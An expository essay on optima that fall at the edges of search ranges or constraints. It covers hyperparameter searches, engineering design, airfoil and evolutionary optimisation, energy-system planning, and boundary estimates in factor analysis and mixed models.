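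Users of scikit-learn have to check for themselves whether a grid search has ended at the edge of its range. The documentation for one common type of classifier says that a range from 0.001 to 1,000 is usually wide enough, and suggests extending the grid if the best settings lie on its boundary.

### Searches that widen their own range

Some versions of Bayesian optimisation start with a small search space and expand it as they go. *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Search Space* (Ha, Rana and colleagues, 2019) derives rules for when to expand and by how much. The method maximises an objective such as accuracy. At every point $x$ it calculates an optimistic value $U(x)$, the model's prediction plus a multiple of its uncertainty, and a pessimistic value $L(x)$, the prediction minus the same amount. It then tests the point in the current space $S$ where $U$ is highest.

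The method expands the space when

$$\max_{x \in S} U(x) \;-\; \max_i L(x_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{t^2} \;\le\; \varepsilon,$$

where the $x_i$ are the points tested so far, $t$ is the number of tests since the last expansion, and $\varepsilon$ is the shortfall that the user will accept. The left side is a cautious estimate of how much better the best point in the space could be than the best one found. Suppose, with invented numbers, that no point in the space has an optimistic accuracy above 0.940, the best tested point has a pessimistic accuracy of 0.935, and $t$ is 10. The left side is then 0.015. If the user accepts a shortfall of 0.02, there is nothing left worth finding in the current space, and the method expands it.

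To decide how far to expand the search space, Ha and colleagues use the fact that data have little effect on a Gaussian process's predictions at distant points, so $U$ levels off at a constant there. They calculate a distance beyond which $U$ must be within $\varepsilon/2$ of that constant. Expanding further would add only points with nearly the same $U$. The new search space is the smallest box that contains everything within that distance of a tested point. Under their assumptions about the objective, which include that its maximum isn't infinitely far away, the method will very probably come within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum after a finite number of tests.

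This rule doesn't depend on whether the best trial is near an edge. Google's check stops once the best trial is well inside the range, but that trial may be on a small local peak, with a higher one outside the range. So an interior optimum doesn't prove that the range was wide enough.

Ha and colleagues tested the method on five standard mathematical functions. Each search began in a randomly placed box whose sides were a fifth as long as those of the full domain. In three dimensions, such a box contains the optimum less than 1 per cent of the time. In 30 runs per function, the method found better values than six of the seven other methods on most functions, usually by a wide margin. The seventh, an earlier expansion method, matched it on three functions and did worse on two.

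They also tuned three models that recognise handwritten digits. For one neural network, the method reached 97.8 per cent accuracy after 12 trials, while the other methods needed more than 24. The comparison between search methods is fair, but the accuracies are probably a little too high because the searches chose settings by their accuracy on the test images. The experiments used a smaller multiple of the uncertainty than the proof requires, because the theoretical value is usually too cautious in practice.

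Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Sub-linear Regret Bounds for Bayesian Optimisation in Unknown Search Spaces*, used a simpler rule that widens the space after every trial, by less each time. In the version they mainly tested, the sides after $t$ trials are

$$1 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{t}$$

times their original length. That is about four times after 10 trials and six times after 100. The sum grows without limit, so the space eventually reaches any optimum that isn't infinitely far away. The method also moves the centre of the space towards the best point found so far, so a good result near an edge pulls the search in that direction, much as a person following the playbook would.

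This method did better on low-dimensional test functions than five others, including that of Ha and colleagues. One of the five, which doubled the search volume at regular intervals, did poorly on most of the functions. When Tran-The and colleagues compared three growth rates on a five-dimensional function, the slowest did best. Expanding too fast wastes trials because the same number of them must cover more space.

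### Searches that prefer the edge

Ordinary Bayesian optimisation, which keeps its range fixed, can give a false alarm because it tends to drift towards the edge. The model's uncertainty is higher at a point in a corner, which has tested neighbours on fewer sides. Bånkestad and Sjölund (2026), in *Understanding Hidden Spatial Preferences in Bayesian Optimization*, measured how strongly this draws the search outwards. They built a test function with several dips of the same shape, near a corner, near an edge, near a face and in the interior, and made one slightly deeper than the rest.

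In three dimensions, 60 per cent of the first five trials after the starting set fell in the corners, which took up 2.5 per cent of the space. Only 2 per cent fell in the interior, which took up 35 per cent. The pattern was the same wherever the deepest dip was, so the model's uncertainty was causing it, not the objective. The search found the deepest dip in 83 per cent of runs when the dip was near a corner, but in only 19 per cent when it was in the interior.

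If the results are noisy and many of the trials are at the edge, the best one can end up there by luck alone. If all settings were equally good, a search that ran 60 per cent of its trials in corners would have its best trial in a corner 60 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent for an even spread. An axis plot helps because it also shows where the trials are. If most of them are at the edge, a best trial there means little until someone has repeated it and compared it with a few trials further in.

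A better model doesn't remove the problem. In *How Many Initial Points Does Bayesian Optimization Need?*, Cheon, Odgers and colleagues (2026) gave the search the exact kernel that had generated the objective, on a grid of 1,331 points with the optimum in the interior. Starting from a single random point, the search still tended to visit distant corners first, and it needed about 94 trials on average to find the optimum. The total fell to about 76 with 16 random starting points, then rose to about 81 with 35 because many of the random trials were unnecessary. *Thompson sampling*, which draws a random curve that fits the data and tests that curve's best point, was hardly affected by the number of starting points but performed worse overall.

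Bånkestad and Sjölund reduced the search's bias toward the edge by giving uncertainty there less weight when choosing the next trial. Early in the search, all three of their weightings did better than the standard method on all ten tasks. However, most of those tasks had an optimum in the interior, and on one function the standard method finished slightly ahead. One task simulated a robot pushing an object, and one of its settings was an angle. The two ends of an angle's range describe the same position, so that setting had limits only because of how the angle was written down. The standard search still spent many trials at the limits of its search space.

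The simplest remedy, from *New Heuristics for Parallel and Scalable Bayesian Optimization* (2018), is to reject any proposed trial on the edge of the range. This saves trials when the range is generous, but it makes a range that is too narrow harder to notice, because the only sign left is a cluster of good trials close to the edge. The made-up data that Siivola and colleagues add at the edge could hide the same mistake. Their method did better than the standard one on 14 test functions, but they had chosen functions with no minimum on the edge.

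### Flat objectives and budgets

The best trial can also fall at an edge by chance if the objective barely changes over the whole range. If a grid has seven values of one hyperparameter and the choice among them makes no difference, the best trial has a 2 in 7 chance of being at one of the two ends. With two such hyperparameters, 24 of the 49 combinations are on the boundary, and with three, 218 of 343 (64 per cent) are. A single best trial on the boundary is therefore less informative when more hyperparameters are tuned at once.

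Google suggests repeating the best trial several times, if compute allows, to see how much the results vary by chance. If results at the edge beat those in the interior by more than that variation, the range is worth widening. Otherwise the setting hardly matters within the range, and the most familiar value or the one that needs the least compute will do.

The budget sets the upper limit for some hyperparameters, most clearly for training time. Google's axis plots normally show the lowest error that a trial reached at any time, so continuing a run can never make its score worse. The longest training time is therefore almost guaranteed to win or tie, unless the other settings change with the length of the run. If the best trials are still improving when they end, Google advises considering more training steps or a different learning rate schedule. Validation error doesn't include the cost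 of more steps, so it can't show whether they are worth paying for.

Larger models often do better too, so an *interior* optimum for model size can be suspicious. Suppose the best trial uses six layers although the search allowed eight. The eight-layer model may have overfitted (memorised its training examples) because the search didn't include enough regularisation. Google recommends trying the largest model again with more regularisation before settling for a smaller one.

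### When the objective is at fault

Overfitting can also push a different hyperparameter to its limit. Anything that makes training less effective can act as regularisation, including a very low learning rate. If the search offers no better way to prevent overfitting, the best trials may gather at the bottom of the learning-rate range. Extending the range downwards would then lower the validation error, but it would be the wrong remedy. The objective is correct, but the search space lacks a proper regularisation setting.

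When the best regularisation strength is zero and the validation data may have leaked into the training data, the most likely problem is the objective itself. Widening the search below zero isn't an option, because a negative penalty would reward the model for memorising. For example, 30 per cent of the validation examples might also appear in the training set (this figure is also invented).

| Regularisation | Error on leaked examples | Error on new examples | Validation error |
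|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 12% | 8.4% |
| Moderate | 8% | 10% | 9.4% |

The search chooses no regularisation, although the moderate setting is better on new examples, which are what the designer cares about. The leak has made validation error a proxy objective that rewards memorising. With these numbers, the search chooses wrongly whenever more than a fifth of the validation examples have leaked. A smaller leak would still make the validation error too low, but the check would miss it because the optimum wouldn't move to the boundary.

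Zero can also be the right regularisation strength. A model that sees each of a very large number of examples only once has little opportunity to memorise them, and regularisation may just slow it down. Repeating the search with validation data that certainly isn't in the training set would distinguish this case from the effect of the leak, since the best strength would still be zero.

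## Engineering design: expected limits and exploited models

In most practical design problems the optimum is at a limit, according to *Constrained Optimization*, a textbook chapter on structural design. The lightest acceptable beam, for example, is only just strong enough. An engineer needs to worry only when a design stops at a limit that nothing in the real problem explains.

### Predicting which limits will bind

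Papalambros and Wilde write in *Model Boundedness* that the easiest and most common mistake in modelling an optimisation problem is to leave something out. Monotonicity analysis, which Wilde demonstrated in 1975, can catch some of these omissions before anyone runs an optimiser. Its main rule is that if the objective keeps improving as a variable changes in one direction, at least one constraint that limits the variable in that direction must hold with equality at the optimum. If no constraint limits the variable in that direction, the model has no sensible optimum and something is missing.

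Suppose a steel beam sticks out one metre from a wall and must carry 1,000 newtons at its free end. Its cross-section is a circle of radius $r$, and the stress must not exceed 100 megapascals. Papalambros and Wilde's textbook, *Principles of Optimal Design*, gives the greatest stress in such a beam as

$$\sigma = \frac{4Fh}{\pi r^3},$$

where $F$ is the load and $h$ the length. A smaller radius reduces the weight, and only the strength requirement stops the radius from shrinking. The stress at the optimum must therefore equal its limit, and the equation gives a radius of 23.4 millimetres without any search.

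If the modeller forgets the strength requirement and searches radii from 5 to 50 millimetres, the optimiser returns 5 millimetres, where the stress would be about 100 times the limit. Monotonicity analysis reveals the mistake without that calculation, because only the search limit stops the radius from shrinking. It would reveal the mistake even if the range started at 25 millimetres, where the optimiser would return a safe beam by luck. It doesn't show whether the model is missing a constraint or a term in the objective. Widening the range, the usual remedy in a hyperparameter search, would only make the beam thinner.

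Designers must repeat the analysis whenever a fixed quantity becomes a variable. *Principles of Optimal Design* gives the example of a shaft between two bearings. The shaft's designer takes its length as given, but may be able to change it after talking with the housing's designer. If the beam's length also became a variable, the best beam would have no length, because both weight and stress would fall as the beam got shorter. The model would need a new constraint on how far the beam must reach.

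### A cylinder with several limits

Williams and Cagan (1994), in *Activity Analysis*, work through Wilde's own example, a hydraulic cylinder with inside diameter $i$, wall thickness $t$ and fluid pressure $p$. The aim is to minimise $i + 2t$, the outside diameter, which stands in for weight. The force $f$ and the stress $s$ in the wall are

$$f = \frac{\pi i^2 p}{4}, \qquad s = \frac{ip}{2t}.$$

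The cylinder must push with at least 1,000 pounds of force. Its wall must be at least 0.05 inches thick, the pressure can't exceed 1,000 pounds per square inch (psi), and the stress can't exceed 30,000 psi.

Only the force requirement stops the inside diameter from shrinking, so the force must be exactly 1,000 pounds. The wall gets thinner until it reaches either its minimum thickness or the stress limit.

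The pressure doesn't appear in the objective, so a second rule applies. A variable that is absent from the objective either doesn't matter, or one binding constraint stops it from rising and another stops it from falling. The force requirement stops the pressure from falling, and either the pressure limit or the stress limit stops it from rising. *Constraint activity for consumer control valve pressure losses* credits the rule to Papalambros and Wilde and applies it to the pump of a heating network.

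That leaves two possibilities. Either the force and stress constraints bind, or the force, thickness and pressure constraints do. With these numbers, no design satisfies the first combination. The second gives an inside diameter of 1.13 inches and a stress of about 11,300 psi. Williams and Cagan's computer took 46.3 seconds to solve the original problem and 8.1 seconds to solve the reduced one. The analysis is useful even with a faster computer, because if the optimiser reports any other combination of binding constraints, there is an error in either the optimiser or the model.

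The analysis can miss an omitted constraint when another constraint limits the same variable. If the modeller leaves out the pressure limit, the stress limit still stops the pressure from rising, so the model passes the check. The optimum is then a pressure of 30,000 psi in a cylinder with an inside diameter of 0.21 inches and walls 0.10 inches thick. The outside diameter is a third of what it was with the pressure limit included.

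This design would probably fail. The stress formula assumes a thin wall, but this wall is as thick as the radius of the hole inside it. The exact formula for thick cylinders gives a stress of 50,000 psi at the inner surface, two thirds above the limit. Without the missing constraint, the optimiser moved to a region where the model doesn't hold. Neither the pressure nor the thickness is at its own limit, and an engineer would expect the two constraints that do bind.

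Monotonicity analysis also requires an objective that only rises or only falls as a variable increases. It can't be used to find the workshop's peak profit in advance, for example, because profit first rises with output and then falls.

*Engineering Design Optimization* advises re-examining any bound that a variable reaches. *Principles of Optimal Design* cautions more generally that a design is optimal only within the scope of its model and the modeller's judgement. Following both means leaving the beam's stress limit alone, unless someone can get better steel, and treating a radius at the bottom of its range as a reason to look for a missing requirement.

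Even a limit set for convenience can be informative. One of Cook's readers quoted the physicist Richard Feynman on choosing a pair of gears with a ratio of 2 to 1, which could have 10 and 5 teeth, 24 and 12, or 48 and 24. Feynman advised picking from the middle of the catalogue, because gears with very many teeth are hard to make and those with very few break easily. A model that includes only the ratio would rate these pairs equally. The catalogue ends roughly where the problems that such a model omits become too severe.

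### A wing shape tuned to one condition

Drela (1998), in *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization*, showed how an optimiser can exploit a narrow specification. He had used traditional methods to design an *airfoil* (the cross-section of a wing) for the human-powered aircraft Daedalus, and wanted to see whether an optimiser could reduce the airfoil's drag. He fixed the *lift coefficient*, which measures lift relative to the wing's area and the airflow, at 1.25. An aircraft needs a higher lift coefficient when it flies more slowly, so a single value represents only one flight condition.

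With no other constraints, the airfoil soon became too thin to build, much like the beam without a strength requirement. Drela then fixed the thickness at two places, the angles of the front and back edges, and the wing's tendency to pitch its nose down. He had to fix the pitching tendency because the optimiser kept increasing it, which would have made the wing's structure heavier. He found these constraints only after several attempts.

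Drela reports that the optimiser then cut the drag at a lift coefficient of 1.25 by 13 per cent, although the drag values he printed imply 16 per cent. But the more freedom the optimiser had to adjust the shape, the narrower the range of lift coefficients over which the drag fell. With 40 adjustable features, the benefit almost disappeared everywhere except at 1.25, and the optimised airfoil was worse than the original for practical purposes.

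The cause was a small bump that the optimiser had added to the wing. Air flowing over this kind of wing separates from the surface and reattaches further back, and the pocket of slow air in between, called a separation bubble, adds drag. The bump filled this pocket, but the pocket moves when the lift coefficient changes. At lower lift coefficients, the air separated from the bump and formed a larger pocket. At higher ones, friction increased quickly and the wing soon stalled.

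A check for variables at their limits would not have found this fault. The drag had levelled off with 40 adjustable shape features, so more freedom would have gained little, and the constraints that held with equality were ones Drela had chosen to fix. The objective in effect covered only one flight condition. The problem showed up when he calculated the drag at other lift coefficients, which the optimisation had not included.

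### More flight conditions, more bumps

To fix this, Drela minimised a weighted average of the drag at several lift coefficients. With two values, 1.0 and 1.5, the airfoil developed two bumps and was still worse in practice than the original, though by less than before. With six values from 0.8 to 1.6, it developed six smaller bumps. Assuming even more values could smooth the bumps away, the result looked slightly better than the original over the lower part of the range, but the shape would have been hard to build with the methods used for human-powered aircraft.

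The remedy worked better on an airfoil for flight close to the speed of sound. Optimising at Mach 0.74 alone (74 per cent of the speed of sound) reduced the drag coefficient by 37 per cent, from 0.0178 to 0.0112, but drag rose considerably at lower speeds. Optimising at four speeds from Mach 0.68 to 0.76 produced an airfoil that seemed an attractive improvement on the original across the range. It still had a hollow underside near the front and a rather thin back edge, which might not be acceptable in a real wing.

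The constraints needed the same kind of repair as the objective. Drela first fixed this airfoil's thickness at a single point, but the optimiser thinned the wing around that point. He then constrained how much the wing's main structural box would strain under load instead, which preserved a reasonable thickness along the whole box. The first constraint resembles Dantzig's limit on bouillon cubes because it restricted only one example of the problem.

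Drela suggested that the number of flight conditions has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of adjustable features. Since each extra condition requires another flow calculation, optimising a detailed shape takes a great deal of computation. Using fewer features reduces the computation but could rule out a much better design, and nobody knows the right number in advance. In his view, airfoil design still involved trial and error, but engineers now adjusted the statement of the problem instead of the shape.

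### Exploiting errors in a simulator

Drela's flow model was good enough for its purpose, and as far as the model could show, the bump would have reduced drag at the chosen condition. Optimisers can also find extreme solutions that score well only because the model is wrong. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects cases from researchers who use *evolutionary algorithms*, which repeatedly make random changes to a set of solutions and keep those that score best.

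In 1997 Robert Feldt used such an algorithm to evolve software that brakes aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on the drums to bring the aircraft to a smooth stop. The score rewarded low stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers.

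Feldt found no bugs in the evolutionary algorithm, so he began to suspect the simulator. The evolved programs sometimes produced a force too large for the computer to store, and the value rolled over to zero. A force of zero causes no stress, so a landing that would have torn the aircraft apart received a perfect score. Feldt was suspicious because the algorithm had reached that score so easily, which would have been unremarkable if the problem had been easy.

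Lehman and colleagues also describe a collaboration between the computer scientist William Punch and a group of physicists who were looking for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. They scored each arrangement with a well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The algorithm put all the atoms at the same point, so the distance between them was zero, the smallest value possible. Presumably nobody had tested the model at that distance, because real atoms never get that close. The physicists changed the model to forbid this arrangement, but the next results broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

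An extreme design can look just as absurd when the model is sound but lacks a constraint. In another of these cases, an evolved lens system performed twice as well as two published designs and met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. A limit on thickness would have fixed that problem. In Feldt's case, a limit on braking pressure could have kept the search within the range where the simulator's arithmetic worked, but the simulator would still have had the error.

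### When the best plan is off the frontier

In public planning, some aims never get into the model. Brill argued in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning* (1979) that the best plan can therefore be one that an optimiser would never return. A model with several aims normally produces a *frontier* of plans that can't do better on one aim without doing worse on another. Every other plan is inferior to some plan on the frontier. As an invented example, suppose a model compares three waste treatment plans on cost and pollution but leaves out the objections of people who live nearby.

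| Plan | Cost | Pollution | Local objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | Severe |
| B | 130 | 25 | Severe |
| C | 104 | 42 | Few |

Plan A is better than plan C on both modelled aims, cost and pollution, so an optimiser won't choose C however it weighs them. If local objections would prevent anyone from building A or B, C is the best plan. Adding the missing aim to the model would put C on the frontier, but planners often can't measure such an aim, or don't learn about it until people see a proposal. Brill concluded that planners should use models to generate alternatives and help people compare them, instead of expecting a model to supply the answer.

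In 1982, Brill, Chang and Hopkins set out a way to do this in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, using land use planning as their example. They pointed out that many solutions can be nearly equal on the modelled aims yet differ drastically from one another. The modeller first finds the lowest cost, then adds a constraint that keeps the cost within a chosen margin of it. Instead of cost, the optimiser then minimises the total of the variables that were above zero in earlier solutions, which pushes it towards a different solution.

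For example, if the diet of corn, milk and bread has no limits on servings, the cheapest version contains only milk and bread. If we allow a margin of 10 per cent and minimise the total servings of milk and bread, the diet has about 3 servings of corn, 9.3 of milk and 10 of bread. The method brings in corn without an invented limit on bread. It also shows that no diet within the margin can have less than 9.3 servings of milk, so milk is close to essential while corn is optional.

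### How different a slightly dearer power system can be

Energy planners now use this approach widely, because political support and public acceptance are hard to put into a cost function. Hajikazemi and Steinke (2026), in *G-ORACLE*, applied it to a 34-country model of the European power system. They allowed total cost to rise 5 per cent above the minimum and then found the smallest and largest possible capacity of each technology.

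| Technology | Smallest capacity | Largest capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Onshore wind | 236 GW | 535 GW |
| Offshore wind, fixed to the seabed | 49 GW | 159 GW |
| Offshore wind, floating | 0 | 78 GW |
| Solar panels, fixed | 184 GW | 1,290 GW |
| Solar panels that follow the sun | 0 | 964 GW |
| Gas turbines | 220 GW | 366 GW |
| Batteries | 0 | 2,336 GWh |
| Hydrogen storage | 0 | 164 TWh |

A planner who saw only the cheapest design would not know that spending up to 5 per cent more would let fixed solar capacity vary sevenfold. If that design had no batteries, the planner would see a corner solution at zero, but would need the range of designs within that 5 per cent to tell whether adding batteries would be expensive.

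The planner can't choose freely from every row, because each range assumes that the other technologies can adjust. Kchaou, Contino and Coppitters (2025), in *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways*, studied systems that would make hydrogen in Morocco and ship it to Belgium, with a margin of 10 per cent. For three of the four ways of carrying the hydrogen, they found designs without solar power, designs without wind power and designs without storage. Giving up one of these required more of something else. For example, a system that shipped pure hydrogen and had little wind power needed more solar panels, more storage and larger electrolysers, the machines that make hydrogen from water.

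Kchaou and colleagues also found that the cheapest design was not typical of the designs within the margin. This is expected in a linear model, because the optimum is at a corner and most of the other designs are further inside. The finding shows that a planner has many typical designs to choose from, but not that they are better than the cheapest one.

Some of this freedom may only allow wasteful spending. Schricker, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Low-Regret Energy System Transition Pathways with Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, studied investment plans for an industrial energy system in Germany under several scenarios for future prices. They kept the plans whose cost stayed within a set percentage of the cheapest possible in every scenario. With a 3.5 per cent margin, the ranges of capacity were already about 60 per cent as wide, on average, as with a 10 per cent margin.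 However, a large share of the ranges was surplus equipment that the system would hardly use. The largest capacities in the European study could also include some surplus, since maximizing solar power means spending whatever is left of the margin on panels.

The results also depend on the margin the modeller chooses. *Exploring near-optimal energy systems with stakeholders* (2025) cites a study which found that the British energy system had historically cost 9 to 24 per cent more than the optimum. A 5 per cent margin would have excluded the system Britain built. That could mean the margin was too small to allow for aims the model left out, or that Britain could have served those aims just as well with a cheaper system. As with Howitt's farmers, the gap between the model and what people did doesn't show which explanation is right.

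## Statistical estimates at the limit: where the sign has been tested

Nobody knows the right model for a farm or a power system. Statisticians can avoid this problem by generating artificial data from a model they chose, fitting right and wrong models to the data, and counting how often an estimate ends at a limit. The objective in most of these studies is the *likelihood*, which measures how probable the data are under given parameter values. The likelihood is usually a sound objective, so the specification error to look for is in the model.

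### Factor analysis and negative variances

*Factor analysis* explains the correlations among many measured variables by a few unmeasured *factors*. Suppose pupils take tests of word problems, reading and arithmetic, and a model assumes that a single ability lies behind all three. We scale the scores so that each test has a variance of 1. Each test then has a *loading* $\lambda$, its correlation with the ability, and an *error variance* of $1 - \lambda^2$, the part of its variance that the ability doesn't explain. If the errors are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Numbering the tests in the order above, the three correlations give

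$$\lambda_1^2 = \frac{r_{12}\,r_{13}}{r_{23}}, \qquad \text{error variance of word problems} = 1 - \frac{r_{12}\,r_{13}}{r_{23}}.$$

A real variance can't be negative, but this estimate is negative whenever $r_{12}\,r_{13}$ exceeds $r_{23}$. Statisticians call this a *Heywood case*. If the software forbids negative values, the estimate usually stops at zero, which also counts as a Heywood case. A variance of zero would mean that the test measures the ability perfectly, which is hard to believe for any school test.

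The table shows four invented situations.

| Source of the scores | $r_{12}$ | $r_{13}$ | $r_{23}$ | True error variance | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ability, unlimited data | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| One ability, 50 pupils | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 | −0.07 |
| Two abilities, unlimited data | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.192 | 0.35 | −0.41 |
| Two abilities, reading test also needs arithmetic, unlimited data | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.408 | 0.35 | 0.17 |

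With 50 pupils, a sample correlation typically differs from a true correlation of 0.25 by about 0.13, so a sample value of 0.19 is unremarkable. That value still makes the estimate negative, even though the model is right.

The one-ability model is wrong when the scores depend on two abilities. Word problems draw equally on reading and arithmetic (a weight of 0.5 on each), while the other tests each measure one ability (a weight of 0.8). The two abilities correlate at 0.3. Word problems therefore correlate well with two tests that hardly correlate with each other, and a single ability can't produce that pattern unless it explains more than all of the variance in word problems. Testing more pupils would only make the estimate of −0.41 more precise.

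### Small samples and wrong models

In the simulations reported in *The effect of sampling error on convergence, improper solutions, and goodness-of-fit indices* (Anderson and Gerbing, 1984), improper estimates were more common in small samples and when each factor had few measured variables. With one of the two methods compared in *Structural equation modeling with factors and composites*, 46 per cent of samples of 20 had a negative error variance, but under 1 per cent of samples of 60 did.

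A wrong model can also cause Heywood cases. In a large simulation, Cooperman and Waller found that the number of variables per factor mattered most, followed by whether the model had the right number of factors, then sample size and the pattern of loadings (cited in Sterzinger, Kosmidis and Moustaki, 2025, *Maximum softly penalised likelihood in factor analysis*).

But a more misspecified model can produce fewer Heywood cases (zero or negative error variances). Chen, Bollen and colleagues (2001), in *Improper Solutions in Structural Equation Models*, simulated two models that combine factors with causal links between them, and misspecified each in several ways. They got fewer Heywood cases as they left out more links between factors and measured variables.

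The last row of the table shows one way this can happen. The reading test now includes some arithmetic (weights of 0.7 and 0.3), so the one-ability model is wrong in two places instead of one. This raises the correlation between reading and arithmetic, and all three estimated error variances are now positive, although the one for word problems is half its true value. Checking the fit wouldn't reveal the error either, because the model has three loadings to adjust and can reproduce the three correlations exactly. A Heywood case is therefore a reason to test the model, but a model can be wrong without producing one.

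Other simulations found almost no connection between Heywood cases and misspecification. *What are the consequences of ignoring cross-loadings in bifactor models?* reports Heywood cases in 4.4 per cent of 200,000 solutions, mostly with weak loadings and samples of 100. They were about equally common whether or not the model was misspecified. In *A unified model-implied instrumental variable approach for structural equation modeling*, a misspecified model fitted by diagonally weighted least squares, a common method, gave proper solutions in every sample of 800. So how strongly a Heywood case counts as evidence against a model depends on which error the modeller made.

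### Is the variance really below zero?

The usual quick repair is to fix the variance at zero, but whether that is enough depends on the cause. Anderson (1987), in *Improper Solutions in the Analysis of Covariance Structures*, studied Heywood cases caused by sampling error alone and found that this repair barely changed the fit or the average loadings. When the model is wrong, the repair removes the improper estimate but doesn't correct the model.

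Sampling error alone should produce estimates only slightly below zero relative to their standard errors. A simple test is to divide the estimate by its standard error. Suppose the −0.41 for word problems has a standard error of 0.3 with 100 pupils. The ratio is −1.4, which doesn't reach the usual one-sided threshold of −1.64. With 900 pupils, the standard error would be about 0.1 and the ratio −4.1, far too low to attribute to chance. The test needs software that allows negative estimates, because stopping the estimate at zero hides how far below zero it would have gone.

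The usual formula for the standard error assumes that the model is correct, which is what is in doubt here. Kolenikov and Bollen (2012), in *Testing Negative Error Variances*, showed which standard errors remain valid under different kinds of misspecification, and compared the tests by simulation. Two of the best tests used standard errors that don't assume a correct model. The *empirical sandwich* calculates the uncertainty from how much individual observations pull the estimates in different directions. The *empirical bootstrap* draws new samples from the data, refits the model to each, and measures how much the estimate varies.

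*Signed root* tests did equally well. They compare the model's fit with the variance free and with it fixed at zero, take the square root of the difference, and give it the sign of the variance estimate. A big improvement in fit then counts against the model only if the estimate is negative. In the earlier study by Chen and colleagues, confidence intervals and four other tests gave similar results, so the choice of test may not always matter much.

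Kolenikov (2009), in *Confirmatory factor analysis*, gives the example of a model of democracy in 153 countries, based on ratings from three sources. The estimated error variance for the competitiveness of nominations was −0.42, with a 95 per cent interval from −2.17 to 1.33. Kolenikov suggested that the true variance might be small and positive, but added that zero would be just as suspicious as a negative number, since no measure of democracy is perfect. The standard errors behind the interval allow for unusual distributions but still assume that the model's structure is correct. Even if the interval is accurate, it is too wide to show that the model is sound.

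Practical advice follows the same logic less formally. In the 2005 thread *Negative Residual Variance* on Mplus Discussion, a forum for users of a statistics program, Bengt Muthén advised changing the model if the negative variance is large and perhaps fixing it at zero if it is small. He had no rule of thumb for what counts as small, but said that a variance wasn't large if fixing it at zero hardly changed the fit.

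Researchers still interpret Heywood cases in opposite ways. *From Binge Scrolling to Problematic Technology Use* (2026) tested two rival models that reversed the proposed order of causes. Both produced Heywood cases, and the researchers dropped both models as possibly misspecified. In *Narcissistic consumption in athletes* (2026), the researchers' own model produced one, and they treated it as a limitation of the estimation, not as evidence against their theory. Either interpretation could be right, but in both studies the researchers kept the theory they preferred. An advantage of a formal test is that it applies the same standard to a favoured model and its rivals.

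### Keeping estimates away from zero

Another approach is to add to the likelihood a penalty that grows without limit as an error variance approaches zero. Sterzinger and colleagues proved that two penalties from earlier work always keep the estimates off the boundary. At their original strength, these penalties biased the estimates badly and, in simulations with three true factors, never led to the right number. Sterzinger and colleagues weakened them so that their influence fades as the sample grows, which removed most of the bias.

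In a data set of 421 people and nine variables, the factors in the ordinary two-factor solution explained about 14 times the variance of the first variable. The weakened penalties reduced this to a more believable 88 per cent, with almost no loss of fit.

The proof doesn't require the model to be correct, so the penalty removes Heywood cases from wrong models too. Using the penalty is sensible when small samples are the likely cause. In the example with two abilities, it would replace −0.41 with a small positive number and hide the clearest sign that one ability isn't enough. Deleting the offending variable is no more reliable, because the problem often moves to another variable.

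### Why ordinary tests need changing

Tests also go wrong when the true value of a parameter lies on a boundary. A *likelihood-ratio test* compares a model that fixes a parameter, say at zero, with one that estimates it. The test statistic is twice the difference between their log-likelihoods. If the true value is zero and the estimate can fall on either side of it, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples and exceeds 3.84 only 5 per cent of the time.

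If the true variance is zero, about half of all samples would put the estimate below zero. When negative values are forbidden, the estimate in those samples is exactly zero, so the models with and without the variance are identical and the likelihood ratio statistic is 0. The correct distribution is therefore half a spike at zero and half the usual chi-squared, a result that *A note on the asymptotic distribution of the Likelihood Ratio Test statistic* (Bertinelli Salucci, Kvellestad and De Bin, 2025) traces to Chernoff in 1954. This lowers the 5 per cent threshold to 2.71. A statistic of 3.2 has a p-value of 7.4 per cent by the ordinary test and 3.7 per cent by the corrected one, so the ordinary test would too often miss a variance that is really there.

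With two parameters on their limits, the mixture changes again. If their estimates are independent, the statistic is zero a quarter of the time, according to *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings* (2022). When a parameter that isn't being tested is also on its limit, an uncorrected test can err the other way and reject too often. For one such case, Bertinelli Salucci and colleagues found that a standard formula from 1987 was wrong because its derivation omitted the constraint that the untested parameter can't be negative.

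### Singular fits in mixed models

Variance estimates also reach zero in *mixed models*, which describe data that come in groups. Suppose the scores of pupils in the same class have a variance of 100, and each class has 10 pupils. If all classes were equally good, chance would still give the class averages a variance of 100/10 = 10. If the averages have a variance of 14, the estimated variance between classes is 14 − 10 = 4. If they have a variance of 8, the estimate is −2, and software that forbids negative variances returns zero.

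Now suppose teachers grade on a curve, so that every class has the same average. The subtraction gives −10, and the software again returns zero. This time the model is wrong, because it can't represent pupils who gain marks at their classmates' expense. The estimate is the same, but the multiplier on the zero limit would be about five times as large with curved grades.

lme4, a widely used package for mixed models in the R language, warns of a "boundary (singular) fit" in such cases. A test log from win-builder (2026), a service that checks R packages, shows the warning in a model of 18 people's reaction times. Someone had added an extra division of the data into two groups, and its estimated standard deviation was 0.000.

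According to lme4's help page, *isSingular*, the check tests whether the variance of any single effect, or of any combination of effects, is within 0.0001 of zero. A fit can therefore be singular even when every variance printed in the results is clearly above zero. The threshold is a convention, and RDocumentation's *check_singularity* describes a similar check in another package that uses 0.00001 by default.

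The help page says that a singular fit can be the true optimum, but warns that the model may be too complex for the data and that standard tests may not apply. It reports no consensus on what to do. Some statisticians simplify the model, while others keep every term that the experiment's design calls for and remove only what prevents a proper fit. Bayesian methods can push the variances away from zero, as the penalties do in factor analysis.

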